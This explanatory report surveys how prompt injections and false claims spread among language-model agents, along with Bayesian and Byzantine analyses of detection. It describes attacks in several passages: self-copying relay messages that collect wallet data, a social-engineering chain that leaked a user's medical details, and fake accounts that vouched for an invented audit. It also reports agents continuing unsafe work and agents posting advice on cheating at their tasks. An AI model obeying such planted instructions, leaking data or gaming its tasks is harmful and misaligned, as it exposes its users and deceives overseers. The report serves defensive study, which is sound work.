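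| Model | Harm on ordinary tasks | Harm when asked directly | Harm when continuing unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

These models rarely did harm unprompted but often continued harm that had already begun. The pattern is clear for DeepSeek and the larger GLM model, while Qwen did almost as much harm when asked directly. Each rate comes from only 20 runs. Wu and colleagues calculate that zero cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so the 0% figures don't show how rare mutation is.

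Using the last column as *q* in the model would also be a mistake. A history that appears to be an agent's own work probably has more influence than a message from another agent. The experiment covered a single handoff, and the tested agents didn't have to pass the strategy on. Wu and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

The last step of the history had a large effect. DeepSeek did no harm when it received a quarter, half or three quarters of the history, but its harm rate rose to 85% when it received all of it, including the pending action. Every run with a shorter history either timed out or ended with the task unresolved, so DeepSeek hadn't recovered in those runs. Counting only harm would not distinguish an agent that stalls from one that recognises the danger.

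To spread, an unsafe strategy also needs a route between agents, and operators may not know that one exists. Wu and colleagues found that two supposedly separate runs of a coding agent shared a network in the agent's default set-up. Using only the agent's ordinary tools, the researchers passed data from one run to the other. They supplied the address themselves, so the test doesn't show that agents would find the route on their own.

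### Spread through shared files

People can also connect agents by exchanging files. *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated this in 36 workplaces and social groups, each with 3 to 12 people. Every person had an assistant with a private memory, and the assistants couldn't message one another. An assistant read a file containing the attack, saved the attacker's content to memory, and copied it into a later file that another assistant read.

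The planted content ranged from false statements about the user, such as that they prefer Coca-Cola, to instructions to keep running the attacker's software. A factual claim can therefore spread in this study, unlike in most other studies of self-copying messages.

The attack was hard to copy exactly because assistants summarised it or left parts out. The main version therefore also included an instruction to send each new file through the attacker's online service, which inserted a fresh copy of the attack. The researchers tuned the attack for each model on simulated groups separate from the test groups, then ran each test group twice.

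| Model | Assistants that saved the planted content | Assistants that also saved the instructions to spread it | Runs reaching a second hop | Runs reaching a fourth hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 93% | 76% |

With DeepSeek, more than a quarter of the assistants kept the planted content but not enough of the instructions to spread it, often because they had reworded the instructions. These assistants account for DeepSeek's gap between the first two columns. They could still rely on the false claim or repeat it in a file where it seemed relevant, and a search for the attack's original wording could miss the reworded instructions in their memories.

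Assistants that read a contaminated file usually adopted its content. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 69% of cases and DeepSeek in 100%. The main limit on spread was how often clean assistants encountered contaminated files, which made up between 18% and 55% of the files they read.

Larger simulations had 30 assistants and three initial files. The attack reached 60–80% of the assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 77% of those on the other models. Assistants infected early went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. These figures depend partly on the design, because the researchers arranged the file exchanges so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily.

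Infected assistants also varied widely around the averages. More than half (53%) infected nobody, and the most active 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one DeepSeek run, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, and 22 of the run's 30 infections traced back to it. The simple model includes only contacts between agents, but here a file could keep infecting the assistants that read it, even after its author's assistant had recovered. Clearing every assistant's memory wouldn't end such an outbreak while the file remained in use.

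The attack was weaker without the attacker's service. The researchers tested this version only on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second hop in 30% of runs. Because the model was different, it is hard to say how much of the drop came from removing the service.

Stronger models took more effort to attack. The search needed 4,002 test jobs to find an attack that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 109 for the easiest model. The researchers stopped the search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when the attack was reaching a second hop about 20% of the time. They don't take this as evidence that Grok is immune, since the search on Luna had looked similarly unpromising at that stage.

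### A bias that no message states

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, showed that a preference can spread without any agent mentioning it. Language models can accidentally associate unrelated things, such as the number 613 and lions. The researchers instructed the first of six agents in a chain to love a number associated with a target animal and share its enthusiasm. They then asked every agent for its favourite animal, and discarded conversations in which an agent had already named the target animal (less than 1% of the total).

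With Qwen2.5 7B, an old and small model, the first agent chose the lion about 20 times as often after discussing a number linked to lions as after discussing a random number. By the sixth agent, the ratio had fallen to about two. The effect was still statistically significant at the sixth agent for only three of the ten animals.

The effect on truthfulness was much smaller. Weckbecker and colleagues chose one set of numbers that made the first agent more accurate on questions about common misconceptions and another that made it less accurate. The third agent's average accuracy was 74.2% with one set and 73.8% with the other. The conference listing for *Thought Virus* replaces "Viral Misalignment" in the title with "Spreading Subliminal Biases", which fits these results better.

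A filter that searched messages for mentions of lions would find nothing, and rewording the messages might not remove the bias. But the associations differ between models, so an agent running on another model could repeat the number without acquiring the preference. The method also shifts general tendencies instead of conveying a specific claim, so it is unlikely to convince a purchasing agent that Cedar charges $745.

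## What has been observed on live agent platforms

In a laboratory, researchers choose the agents, the message and how often the agents meet, whereas agents on a live platform have histories, reputations and other tasks. Microsoft Research attacked agents on an internal live platform, and several of its attacks worked. On Moltbook, a public social network for agents, many people and agents have tried to spread self-copying messages, but there is little evidence that any message got past its first readers.

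### Four attacks on Microsoft's internal platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on more than 100 agents, each acting for a human user, called its principal. The agents ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models, all since superseded. A timer activated each agent every few minutes. The agents could post and vote in a public forum, message one another privately, schedule meetings, send money and trade goods. They had been doing this for weeks before the tests. The platform's basic protections included a 30-minute wait between posts and a reputation system that removed certain tools from agents with low scores.

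The researchers played the attacker and identified four risks that they consider specific to networks:

- Propagation: a message gets each agent to pass it on, and collects private data along the way.
- Amplification: a false claim posted by a trusted agent leads other agents to produce false evidence for it.
- Trust capture: the attacker controls the agents that a victim turns to for confirmation.
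- Invisibility: a request passes through an unsuspecting agent, so the target can't see who started it.

To test propagation, the researchers sent one agent a message describing a relay game. The agent was to look up private data in its principal's wallet, send it back, and forward the instructions to another agent of its choice. All six agents in the test group did this. The message then returned to the first agent and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached their action limits. By then it had used over 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' principals.

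In the invisibility test, the attacker told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask that agent about its set-up. The first agent wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the attacker's message. Over five messages, the second agent disclosed its principal's medical schedule, pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation, and the first agent passed all of this to the attacker.

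Microsoft Research says that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these attacks. This claim seems too strong for the relay game, since a researcher could send the same message to a single agent and see whether it complied. It is more convincing for amplification, which depends on how many agents respond to one another.

### A false accusation that gathered evidence

The amplification test most closely resembles the spread of a false belief. The researchers manipulated a reputable agent into posting a false claim on the forum that another agent was behaving suspiciously. They then nudged a few other agents to upvote the post and add comments with made-up support. The researchers posted nothing themselves.

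The accusing agent's principal had neither written nor approved the post, which drew 299 comments from 42 agents. The accusing agent wrote 108 of the comments. Other agents invented supporting details, such as that the accused had been "probing for access permissions". One agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

Votes and comments made the post more visible and drew more commenters, some of whom added new false details for later readers to find. In the debate experiments, by contrast, the misinformed agents all started from one fixed passage. Suppose an analyst agent posts that Cedar charges $745 for a laptop, and other agents reply that they have seen the same price or that Cedar is clearing old stock. A purchasing agent looking for confirmation will find plenty, even though nobody has contacted Cedar.

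Not all of the 42 agents that commented accepted the accusation. Microsoft Research doesn't report how many of them the attacker had nudged, so it's unclear how much of the false evidence was spontaneous. "Behaving suspiciously" is also a vague charge that almost any detail can seem to support. A price is more specific, and an agent with access to Cedar's website could check it.

Checking a claim is only useful if the attacker doesn't control the sources used to check it. In the trust capture test, the attacker registered three accounts with official-sounding names. Each account messaged the victim about the same invented audit and named the other two as contacts who could confirm it. One victim received all three messages within eight seconds, which might have made a person suspicious, but it replied with the names of five agents it had been messaging, a summary of each conversation, and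 the timestamps and message counts. Another victim added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. ToxicBench exposed the same weakness in agents that rechecked a false result against falsified data and never corrected it.

### The agents that refused

Some agents rejected the invented audit, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". A few also became more cautious over time without anyone telling them to. One, whose instructions contained only a general line about protecting private data, began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content. After the attacks set off a discussion, another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the forum's top posts. Other agents later echoed its language when refusing attacks that had previously succeeded.

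The manifesto probably spread much as the false accusation did, because it was popular and visible and other agents repeated it. So the forum can spread good norms as well as false claims, but agents can't use popularity to tell them apart. The researchers had no comparison group of agents that hadn't seen the manifesto, so the later refusals could have had another cause, such as the agents' memory of earlier attacks.

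### The Moltbook archive

Moltbook is a Reddit-style discussion site whose users are supposed to be AI agents. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that it had more than 1.5 million users by late February 2026. Papadopoulos and colleagues, who ran the chain experiments with self-copying messages, also searched for such messages in an archive of Moltbook posts up to 18 March 2026.

The archive held 1.4 million posts. The researchers removed about half because they mentioned a token that was the subject of a long spam campaign. They searched the rest for phrases such as demands to repost something or change an identity file, which left about 35,000 candidates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified about 2,000 of these, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something like a self-copying message. To see whether any had worked, the researchers looked for other posts that contained the same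 links, unusual names or ten-word sequences, or had a similar meaning.

In almost every group of similar posts that at first looked like an outbreak, one account or a handful had written most of the posts, and the rest stopped soon after those accounts did. The most prominent message invited agents to post on a particular board about life with their humans, and to append the full invitation to all their future posts. Seven accounts posting at the same regular intervals, probably run by one person, produced most of the traffic. Some other agents accepted the invitation, but there is no evidence that the message spread from them to any more agents.

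A mock religion called Crustafarianism was a partial exception. One account still wrote most of the posts, but other agents' activity continued briefly after that account slowed down. The religion's installation command replaced an agent's identity file and memory with the religion's own text, so it didn't have to rely on persuasion. Even so, fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from other agents. Human owners who found the religion funny or interesting may also have caused some of the spread. In their local imitation of Moltbook, Papadopoulos and colleagues used a similar installation script that overwrote the identity file, and it spread moderately among Gemini 3 Flash agents.

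Papadopoulos and colleagues describe their analysis as rough, and it would have missed several kinds of spread. The keywords find only explicit attempts, so a post giving a false price without asking anyone to repeat it would probably never have reached the judge. The archive doesn't show whether an agent silently saved a message or ran a command. Agents were also asked to recruit for Crustafarianism on Discord and Slack, and the archive wouldn't include any success there. A search for copied posts could easily miss a pile-on like the one at Microsoft, where dozens of agents commented on a single post.

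### Why the two platforms gave different results

The relay message at Microsoft went privately to one agent at a time, and each agent had to choose the next recipient. A Moltbook post, like any repost of it, competes with thousands of others. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied nine days of activity on Moltbook and found little real conversation. They classed 88.8% of comments as shallow and measured reciprocity between agents at 4.1%. But adversarial posts received six times as much engagement as ordinary ones, so a lack of attention can't be the whole explanation.

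Agents on Moltbook had many chances to read something harmful. 10a Labs classified 228,684 posts from the site's first weeks and found that 3,378, or about 1.5%, were explicitly malicious. These included attempts to collect passwords and commands for the reader to run on its own computer. An agent that read 100 random posts would have had a 77% chance of seeing at least one malicious post. 10a Labs's headline figure of 18% harmful posts is less useful, because most of those are "manipulative", a category it warns may be too broad. None of these figures measures how many agents followed malicious instructions.

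It is also hard to know which posts came from agents. The site's test for keeping humans out is easy to bypass, and people can post through agent accounts. 10a Labs identified two spam campaigns that posted in bursts, peaking at about 5,000 posts in one minute. A few people with scripts can therefore create what looks like a movement among agents.

### Demonstrations on products in use

Researchers have also attacked products that companies and individuals already use. Several of these attacks involve a shared file, a stored memory or a second agent.

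En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), by the researcher Håkon Måløy, presents an "AI worm" that spreads through Word documents. Word documents suit the attack because people constantly send them to colleagues, whose own assistants may then read them. Måløy gave Microsoft the prompts, videos and steps needed to reproduce the attack, and worked with the company on analysis and mitigation. They extended the planned 90-day coordination period twice, and Måløy published after 144 days, in July 2026.

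A shared project folder can also carry an attack. The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026) describes how a specially written workspace could make Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, leak sensitive data. The user only had to open the workspace and send the agent a message, as they normally would with a new project.

*Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes another demonstration, in which a single phishing link could have let an attacker use the builder to create malicious agents. Because the attack started with a phishing link, it may not count as indirect prompt injection.

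News coverage often groups different flaws together. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) covers four attacks that research teams published within about ten days in July, including one that used poisoned memory. In another, a browser extension faked a user's click to start one of nine built-in tasks in Claude for Chrome, which could then read the user's email, documents and calendar. The assistant never checked whether the click was real. An ordinary software fix could remove this serious flaw without making the model better at resisting planted text.

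### Criminal and state-aligned use

Criminals have also begun to target agents, but no public report appears to document a criminal attack that spread from one agent to another. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) explains that the self-copying injections OpenAI disclosed in September came from GPT-Red, the company's internal testing system.

Most of the evidence of hostile use concerns text or tools left where an agent might find them. One example is the websites Mascellino described, which had hidden text meant to trigger cryptocurrency payments. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* summarises reports by Google and the security company Forcepoint, which both found instructions planted on public web pages. Google drew on a crawl of 2 to 3 billion pages a month but left out social media. Forcepoint searched for patterns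 such as "Ignore previous instructions", which finds crude attacks more easily than persuasive ones.

Criminals are also developing tools for indirect prompt injection, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET has seen a large rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets for agents in open-source repositories. One malicious toolset could reach many agents through separate downloads, without any agent passing it to another.

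A Russia-aligned group used prompt injection to protect its own malware. *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes text about nuclear weapons inside a malicious script, presumably to make an AI system refuse to analyse the code. If the system's report went to other agents, they might never learn that the script was dangerous.

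Agents can also share information through a public page when no attacker is involved. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents made to a German programmers' wiki, including advice on how to cheat at the agents' tasks.

### The attempts that nobody counts

Unlike a simulation, a demonstration on a real product proves that an attack route exists in software people use. It doesn't show how often the route works. Measuring that requires counting all the attempts, and neither researchers nor criminals usually publish their failures. Microsoft Research gives no success rates for its attacks.

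Many planted instructions probably fail because no agent reads them. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) added malicious text to 11 standard document collections and asked ordinary questions. The search software never retrieved the text. When they added a short string of words to get it retrieved, much as ToolHijacker does, the software returned it nearly every time. Finding such a string could cost as little as $0.21 per question. In a laboratory test of a multi-agent system running on GPT-4o, one email containing such a string got the system to send out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in over 80% of trials. Whether a planted instruction usually succeeds or almost always fails could therefore depend on the added string, and counts of planted instructions on the web don't show which ones have it.

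Undetected successes cause the opposite error. A person may notice an emptied wallet, but an order for forty laptops from Cedar looks like any other order. A company that overpaid by $2,200 might never find out that a planted note had influenced its agents.

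## Why false and honest information look alike to a receiving agent

A receiving agent can judge a message only by its text and by whatever else it knows or can look up. If a tampered price service and an honest one would both send "Cedar, $745", the analyst can't tell from the text which one sent it. How serious this is depends on what else the analyst has, such as a second opinion, a record of where the price came from, or access to Cedar's own website.

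### A liar and an honest mistake

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. To compare two explanations of a wrong price, it multiplies their earlier odds by how much likelier the message is under one than under the other:

odds of tampering after the message = odds before × P(message | tampering) / P(message | mistake)

Suppose that one wrong price in ten comes from tampering and the rest come from mistakes, such as an expired promotion. The odds of tampering start at 1 to 9. If a tampered service and a mistaken one are equally likely to return $745, the odds stay at 1 to 9, however carefully the analyst reads the message.

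In practice the two probabilities may differ. If tampered services were three times as likely to return a price that undercuts every rival, a price of $745 would raise the odds of tampering to 1 to 3. But an attacker who knew that analysts looked for this could choose a price that didn't undercut every rival. The argument holds exactly only if the attacker copies honest messages perfectly, but real attackers have a reason to come as close as they can.

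In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) divide unreliable agents into faulty ones, which follow the rules but make mistakes, and adversarial ones, which may send anything. They treat the two as indistinguishable to agents receiving their messages. For a single laptop order, the difference hardly matters because the company overpays either way. It matters more afterwards, since a faulty agent may correct itself when asked again and an adversarial one won't.

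The sender's stated confidence doesn't help a receiving agent tell false information from honest information, because a liar can state any confidence it likes. Lee and colleagues tested an existing method that favours answers whose senders report high confidence, using groups of seven agents running on GPT-5 and GPT-4o. One agent in each group was adversarial and always reported full confidence. In fully connected groups, accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% before discussion to 14.3% after it. Cautious wording doesn't help either, and POTEMKIN's agents may even have penalised true claims for it.

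### A false price and a true one

The analyst more urgently needs to know whether Cedar really charges $745. The message does carry information about this, because a service that is usually right is more likely to report $745 when that is the real price. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) sets out how much a perfectly rational reader should learn from such a report, which depends on how often the source is wrong and which wrong answers it tends to give.

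Suppose the service is right 95% of the time. The analyst knows that Cedar normally charges $845, so it starts with odds of 20 to 1 against $745. If the service's errors are spread evenly over a hundred wrong prices, it will return exactly $745 by mistake only 0.05% of the time. A report of $745 is therefore 1,900 times more likely if that is the real price than if it isn't, and the analyst should now put the odds at 95 to 1 in favour of $745.

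If all the errors instead come from an attacker who always chooses $745, the report is only 19 times likelier when the price is real than when it isn't, and the analyst should put the chance that it's real at slightly under 50%. The message and the service's error rate are the same as before, but the right conclusion is different because it depends on where the errors come from, which the analyst can't see.

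In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to claims that look the same whether true or false. Each agent read a claim, such as that someone had approved an expense, and could then take a protected action, such as paying, ask for confirmation or do nothing. The researchers ran every case twice with identical messages, once with the claim true and once with it false. In the false cases, Claude Sonnet 5 took the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often when the claim came with authenticated authority than when it did not, and Nemotron 3 Super did so 33 to 38 points more often. Authority also made both models take the action more often in the true cases, and the gap between true and false cases never exceeded 4.2 points. No model could have distinguished them much better, because the agents saw the same information in both.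 The experiment therefore shows how readily the models defer to authority, but not whether they can recognise the truth.

### Why most alarms can be false

A detector can do better than chance only if false results usually differ from honest ones in some way it can measure. Suppose a detector catches 90% of false results and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 1% of results are false, then 10,000 results include 100 false ones, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 90 of the 585 flagged results, or about 15%, are false.

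| Situation | False results flagged | Honest results flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of results are false | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Same, but the detector catches every false result | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Same, but it flags only 0.5% of honest results | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| 0.1% of results are false | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

Cutting the false alarm rate helps far more than catching the last ten false results. Axelsson (2000) made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. In his example, a small computer installation produces a million log entries a day, of which 20 come from intruders. If the software flags all 20 and raises a false alarm on just one in every 100,000 other entries, a third of its alarms are still false. He thought operators would soon learn to ignore a system that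 did much worse.

The effect is just as strong for false content produced by language models. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking software, estimates that if 2% of citations were fabricated, about 24 of every 25 citations GPT-5.1 flagged would be genuine.

False alarms add up over a task, just as successful injections add up over many documents. If each honest result has an independent 5% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 23% of wholly honest runs with five tool calls (1 − 0.95⁵) would stop needlessly. This formula is a fair guide to real detectors. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on tasks that averaged about three and a half tool results. A detector that flagged 3.5% of honest results stopped 12.4% of tasks, close to the formula's prediction of about 12%. Another flagged 29.5% of honest results and stopped 59.8% of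 tasks, fewer than the predicted 71% or so.

### Three votes and one price service

Suppose three analysts each have a 20% chance of wrongly naming Cedar as the cheapest supplier instead of Birch. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.8% of cases (0.2³) and exactly two are wrong in 9.6% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8). A majority vote is therefore wrong in 10.4% of cases, about half as often as one analyst. With five analysts, it is wrong in 5.8%.

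If all three analysts believe the same false tool result, voting doesn't help. Most real groups would make some shared mistakes and some independent ones. Suppose that the price service misleads all three analysts in 10% of cases, and that independent mistakes in the other cases bring each analyst's error rate up to 20%. The majority is then wrong in 13.1% of cases. Adding more analysts can't bring that below 10%, because the service misleads everyone in that share of cases. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as a group grows, the error rate of its majority approaches the share of situations in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

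Language models also share errors without sharing a source. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether claims, answers, mathematical solutions and programs were correct. Asking one model the same question several times was nearly useless, because it kept making the same errors. Between open-weight models from different families, the estimated error correlation averaged about 0.6, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. By their formula, an infinitely large group of models with that correlation, each right 80% of the time, would still be wrong about 14% of the time.

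In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), though identifying that model requires an answer key.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes a case closer to the false price. Three models, each right about 82% of the time, had to decide how real-world events had turned out. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right less often than that. When one model failed, the others often failed too, typically because the evidence they had retrieved was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

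### The Byzantine generals

Computer scientists studied unreliable messages long before language models existed. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagine generals who surround a city and must agree on a plan, although some may be traitors. Suppose a commander orders the first of two lieutenants to attack, but the second lieutenant tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave them different orders. The first lieutenant receives the same two messages in both cases, so he can't tell which of the others is the traitor.

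A third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants all reach the same decision because they have the same three reports. When messages are unsigned, a group can cope with *m* traitors only if it has at least 3*m* + 1 members, so it needs four members to cope with one traitor and seven to cope with two.

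Signatures remove this limit. If nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or secretly alter a signed order, the second lieutenant can't invent an order from the commander. If the commander signs two contradictory orders, the lieutenants can compare them and see that he is the traitor. Three generals can then cope with one traitor, and larger groups can cope with any number.

Neither result ensures that the agreed answer is true. Lamport and colleagues discuss a faulty radar that gives a meaningless reading, which is the equivalent of a false tool result. Their method guarantees only that every loyal computer uses the same reading, so they recommend several separate radars for important data. Four loyal purchasing agents would satisfy the bound and could still all agree that Cedar charges $745.

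The proof assumes that loyal members follow the procedure exactly. Language-model agents may not, so groups of them may not even reach agreement. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), one disruptive agent was enough to prevent agreement among agents running on small Qwen3 models. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that agents could fail to agree even in groups large enough to satisfy the bound. Conventional software that filtered the agents' proposals restored agreement in fully connected groups.

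### How a guess becomes a finding

Summaries can make two different messages look alike. Suppose the price service lists Cedar at $745 with a note that it last updated the price nine days ago. The researcher agent writes, "Cedar seems to be $745, but the listing may be out of date." The analyst shortens this to "Cedar is cheapest at $745." The purchasing agent then reads in the analyst's justification that research found Cedar to be the cheapest supplier.

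None of the agents has lied, and each sentence is a fairly normal summary of the one before. But the purchasing agent would have received the same words if the researcher had phoned Cedar and confirmed the price. The summaries have removed the price's provenance, the record of where it came from and who passed it on, so the purchasing agent can't tell whether the price was a guess or a finding, as the researcher could.

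*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem in web searches, where an agent that checks the final answer receives polished text without the doubts that came up during the search. Passing on a confidence score may not solve it. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a score can be passed on without the claim it applied to. For example, the researcher might be 70% sure that the listing is current, and the purchasing agent might read this as 70% confidence in the whole recommendation.

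In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed claims that Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts through a chain of five agents built on small models (4 to 8 billion parameters). They told each agent to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but gave it no means of verification. They then measured how much of each summary had no support in the original claim.

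| Chain | Unsupported share after one agent | Unsupported share after five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same model throughout, text only | 21% | 31% |
| Five different models, text only | 6% | 59% |
| Same model throughout, with a provenance record | 1% | 2% |

The provenance record gave the claim's source, its evidence, its history and whether it had any support. With the record, about 97% of the final summaries kept the original claim's meaning, compared with 63% without it. The record may not account for all of this difference. Agents that received it also had to return the claim in a fixed format with its own field, which may have led them to copy the claim instead of rewriting it. The experiment measured whether the claim and its label survived, but not whether an agent that read "unsupported" would refuse to act on the claim.

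### What can tell them apart

A second source helps if it can be right when the first is wrong. Suppose the analyst that put the chance of $745 at slightly under 50% checks another service with the same error rate, which also reports $745. If the two services' errors are independent, the odds rise to about 18 to 1 in favour of $745. If the second service copies its prices from the first, the odds shouldn't change. Independent sources are often available for public facts such as list prices, but not for something only Cedar knows, such as its stock. It can also be hard to tell whether sources are independent, as the accounts that vouched for one another on Microsoft's platform showed. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that agents store the evidence and source behind each claim, and give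 agreement less weight when it seems to come from one source.

A signed record can prove who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. Cedar could sign a quotation, and the purchasing agent's software could check the signature no matter how many agents had summarised the price. Cedar would need a signing key, and the company would need a trustworthy way to know which key is Cedar's. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that messages between agents typically lack cryptographic authentication, so most systems would need to have it added. A provenance record written as ordinary text is weaker, because a liar can write one too. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes that an attacker can also disguise an untrusted origin by getting the agent itself to summarise the material, so the system needs to attach the origin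 when it first stores the information.

The signature check also has to happen outside the model. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues attached invalid proofs of approval to false claims, Nemotron 3 Super and Llama 4 Maverick still requested the protected action in more than half of cases. The payment software checked the proofs itself and carried out none of the requests, but it would have paid on a false claim with a valid signature. Requiring two signatures out of three forces an attacker to compromise two signers instead of one, but it may also hinder honest users. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 5 took the action in only 0.8% of the cases where it was justified.

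An agent can tell false information from honest information by checking the raw data, if the data is still there and the attacker hasn't altered it. In ToxicBench, nearly every false answer was corrected when this condition held, and none were when it didn't. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues gave agents the authoritative record after the payment software had refused a request, all 257 responses were safe. In the laptop purchase, the researcher could look at Cedar's website, but the purchasing agent may have no tool to do that. The agent must also act on the result of the check. Kawada and Kellis found that on some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them.

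Verifying some facts requires effort, such as a phone call to Cedar's sales desk. Suppose each call costs $20 and the company places 10,000 orders like this one, of which 1% rest on a false price that would cost it $2,200 per order. Calling about every order would cost $200,000 and save $220,000, while calling about only the 585 that the detector flags would cost $11,700 and save $198,000. A detector can therefore be worth having even if most of its alarms are false, as long as the follow-up check is cheap and reliable.

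These savings depend on the detector's 90% catch rate, which is optimistic for a plain false price with no suspicious text around it. The company must also be able to wait for an answer before it pays. That is easy when it is buying forty laptops, but not when an agent makes thousands of small purchases an hour and a $20 call could cost more than the mistake.

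## Tests of detectors and defences

Researchers have tested defences that examine the messages between agents, the activity inside a model, the handoffs between agents, the design of the whole system, or the records that agents keep. Most of the tests used planted instructions, or falsehoods that a model could have recognised from its own knowledge. Cedar's false price of $745 is not an instruction, and a model could not recognise it as false from its own knowledge, so most of these defences would probably miss it.

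### Correcting messages between agents

*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) presents ARGUS, which places a corrective agent on the links between the other agents. The corrective agent checks each message sentence by sentence, compares doubtful claims with its own model's stored knowledge, and rewrites the message with a correction worded to persuade the recipient. It also guesses what the attacker wants the group to believe. ARGUS chooses which links to watch in the next round based on these guesses and on how central and how busy each link is, though in the experiments it watched every link but one.

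To test ARGUS, the researchers created MisinfoTask, a set of 108 tasks for teams of three to six agents. GPT-4o drafted the tasks and people removed the unsuitable ones. Each task comes with four to eight plausible arguments for a false claim. The researchers planted the claim in one agent's standing instructions, in the agents' shared document collection, or in the output of a simulated tool. After five rounds, GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10 how closely the team's final answer matched the attacker's goal, and judged whether the team had completed its task.

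The table averages results for GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all long out of date. G-Safeguard is an earlier defence that uses a trained classifier to find risky agents and then cuts their links to the others.

| Where the falsehood entered | Match with attacker's goal: no defence | G-Safeguard | ARGUS | Tasks completed: no defence | G-Safeguard | ARGUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
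| One agent's instructions | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 67.6% | 67.1% | 75.5% |
| Shared documents | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 | 69.5% | 70.5% | 74.5% |
| Tool results | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 84.1% |

G-Safeguard matched ARGUS at keeping false tool results out of the final answer, but teams using it completed no more tasks than they did without a defence. Cutting off an agent probably also removes its legitimate work.

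Without an attack, the match score was 1.3 and teams completed 87.5% of their tasks, so ARGUS undid only about two fifths of the damage on each measure. The paper's headline improvement of 10.33% in task success is relative, and corresponds to a rise of about 7 percentage points, from 70.8% to 78.0%.

Giving the corrective agent the true facts lowered the match score for false tool results only from 2.8 to 2.5. ARGUS monitors the links between agents, so the agent that called the tool still read the false result directly. Other agents may also have ignored the corrections.

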